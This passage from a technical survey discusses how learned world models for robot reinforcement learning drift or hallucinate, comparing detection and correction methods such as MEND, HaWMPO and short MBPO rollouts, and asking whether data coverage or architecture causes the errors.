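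MEND learns what real transitions look like from about 500 trajectories. It takes two successive latent states, adds random noise to the second and trains a network $s$ to point back towards the clean version, given the first. For a predicted state $\hat z$, the network returns one arrow per patch:

1. The total length of the arrows measures how implausible the whole prediction is.
2. The length of each arrow shows how suspicious its patch is.
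3. The correction moves the patches along their arrows, by $\sigma^2 s(\hat z \mid z_t, \sigma)$ for a noise scale $\sigma$.

When the noise scale $\sigma$ is small, a state at distance $r$ from the nearest valid one has a score vector of length about $r/\sigma^2$. The full correction multiplies this vector by $\sigma^2$, so it moves the state a distance of about $r$. MEND takes ten smaller steps and pulls the state back towards the original prediction, which prevents large edits.

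To test detection, Alrasheed and colleagues counted predictions with above-median error as hallucinated. MEND's AUROC was 0.80 in a simple environment with a wall and 0.69 in a maze, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a basic density estimate. It located the wrong patches better in the maze, with an average precision of 0.87 against 0.71 (random guessing gives 0.50).

Because the detector doesn't use the action, it can't flag a state that a different action would have produced, such as a robot that keeps rolling after a command to brake. Giving the detector the action brought no improvement.

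The correction improved single predictions only slightly, and correcting just the first step of a rollout had no lasting effect. Correcting every step lowered the error by 8.2% at the first step, 5.6% at the fifth and 3.5% at the ninth. Ten passes through the network also take about five times as much computation as the prediction itself.

Correcting a rollout towards the nearest valid state could even remove a hazard from the rollout. If a rollout places the robot half inside a pillar, the nearest state in the training data may be just beside the pillar, especially if the data contain few collisions. The corrected rollout would then show a near miss instead of a collision. Alrasheed and colleagues didn't test a controller, so the effect on constraint violations is unknown. They also propose fine-tuning the world model on the predictions MEND flags, which would reduce drift at its source,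 but they haven't tried it.

### Learning less from doubtful rollouts

Some errors will remain after any of these repairs, and an agent can give the affected rollouts less influence on its policy. *HaWMPO* does this for robot policies that learn inside a large video model. A separate network gives each imagined clip of eight frames a hallucination score $H$ between 0 and 1, and the reward becomes

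$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R.$$

The network learned this score from generated clips that the researchers compared with real recordings of the same actions. The comparison covered visual features, depth, motion and image quality. On 50 clips labelled by people, 18 of them as hallucinated, the score's AUROC was 0.94. Image quality alone had an AUROC of 0.31, worse than guessing, so the better-looking clips tended to be the hallucinated ones.

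Across three groups of simulated manipulation tasks, success rose from 60.9% without the hallucination score to 63.7% with it. Most of the gain came from one group, where success rose by 8.0 points, while success fell by 2.4 points in another. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 1 turned that loss into a gain of 2.2 points. The best $\alpha$ therefore depends on the task, and finding it required testing outside the world model, as Ha and Schmidhuber needed real games to choose their temperature. On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for the closest competitor, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

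The formula suits rewards better than penalties. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $H = 0.8$, an imagined success worth 1 still earns 0.76, but a crash penalty of −40 shrinks to −30.4, so doubt about the clip weakens the penalty. ActSafe's rule suits safety better because it adds ensemble disagreement to the predicted cost. Its tests also counted violations, whereas *HaWMPO* reports only success rates. The Lucid world model's trust-weighted returns avoid the problem by relying more on the critic as trust falls.

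The simplest method is to shorten the rollouts. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), an agent from 2019, limits them to five steps. In Hiremath's comparison it had the lowest drift, 1.23 against 2.14 for GIRL and 4.81 for DreamerV3, partly because errors have little time to build up over five steps. However, it needed four times as much real experience, which gives a robot more chances to collide with something. The driving agent that Li, Cao and colleagues tested earned more reward with 5-step rollouts than with 20-step ones, so the best length depends on how fast the model's errors grow.

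Short rollouts can also end before any harm occurs. Suppose the small wheeled robot needs eight steps to stop. When it is seven steps from the pillar, it can no longer avoid a collision, but a five-step rollout ends before the impact, so only the cost critic can account for it. Shortening the rollout therefore replaces errors in the dynamics with possible errors in the critic, which can also underestimate cost. Hiremath's comparison covers drift and return but doesn't show how this tradeoff affects violations.

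*VPFlow* does not aim for low drift. Its imagined latent states were further from the encoded real states than those of a model trained to predict states, but their predicted values were closer to those of the real states. Matching values may be more useful than matching states if the agent only has to reach a goal. If it also has to avoid harm, the model would need to match predicted costs as well, but *VPFlow* was tested only on reaching goals.

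### Is coverage the main cause?

Hansen and Wang's interventions show that data matter a great deal, but they leave open how much architecture matters, because every dynamics model in the study had the same design. One of their baselines, the number of training frames per task, barely predicted hallucination, which suggests that the amount of data alone doesn't explain it. Its AUROCs were 0.596 for ignored actions and 0.534 for failed rollouts, where 0.5 is chance.

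Frame count is a crude measure of coverage because an hour of video of a swinging pendulum may repeat the same few positions. Distance to the nearest training examples measures coverage more directly. It scored 0.814 and 0.731, which is clearly better than chance but leaves many errors unexplained.

Attractor behaviour is harder to explain by missing data. Berger and colleagues found errors in rollouts from familiar starting states, and missing data are an unlikely cause of these unless low ensemble disagreement is a poor sign of coverage. For unfamiliar starting states, a lack of data explains why the model predicts poorly, but not why its rollouts return to familiar states, whereas the non-latent model's predictions became unstable.

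Berger and colleagues suspect that the latent model's design causes drift, and they expect that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve it. They suggest restructuring the latent space or changing how the model infers latent states, but they tested neither.

Coverage and architecture could also cause drift together. If most recorded stumbles end in recovery, a model biased toward familiar outcomes will imagine recovery too often. Recording more falls might then change which outcome the model imagines without removing the bias. One could test this by training the same RSSM on datasets with different numbers of falls and starting every model from the same stumble. If the imagined body still recovered after training on many falls, the architecture would be the more likely cause.

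A firmer limit is that more video cannot reveal quantities that no camera shows, such as how full a bottle is when full and empty bottles look the same. The rice recordings of Kim and colleagues already covered both full and empty bottles. With unlimited colour video of the same kind, a model could learn how often a given tilt causes a spill, but it could not predict whether a particular bottle will spill if it looks the same full or empty.

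In Kim and colleagues' wax experiment, using infrared images as a training target reduced failures without more coverage. The experiment counted safety failures, unlike the tests of GIRL, MEND and *HaWMPO*. It can't show whether the latent state or the dynamics improved, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. One could also call the missing infrared images a coverage gap, but "coverage gap" would then mean any information the model lacks, and the claim would be true by definition.

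According to Mootz and colleagues, a wider safety margin can make up for errors in the latent model's predictions. It can't account for the fiber defect, their term for how much true safety varies among physical states that the encoder can't tell apart. If the same latent state represents both a robot one metre from a pillar and a robot touching it, the distance is uncertain by a metre, however accurately the model predicts the next latent state.
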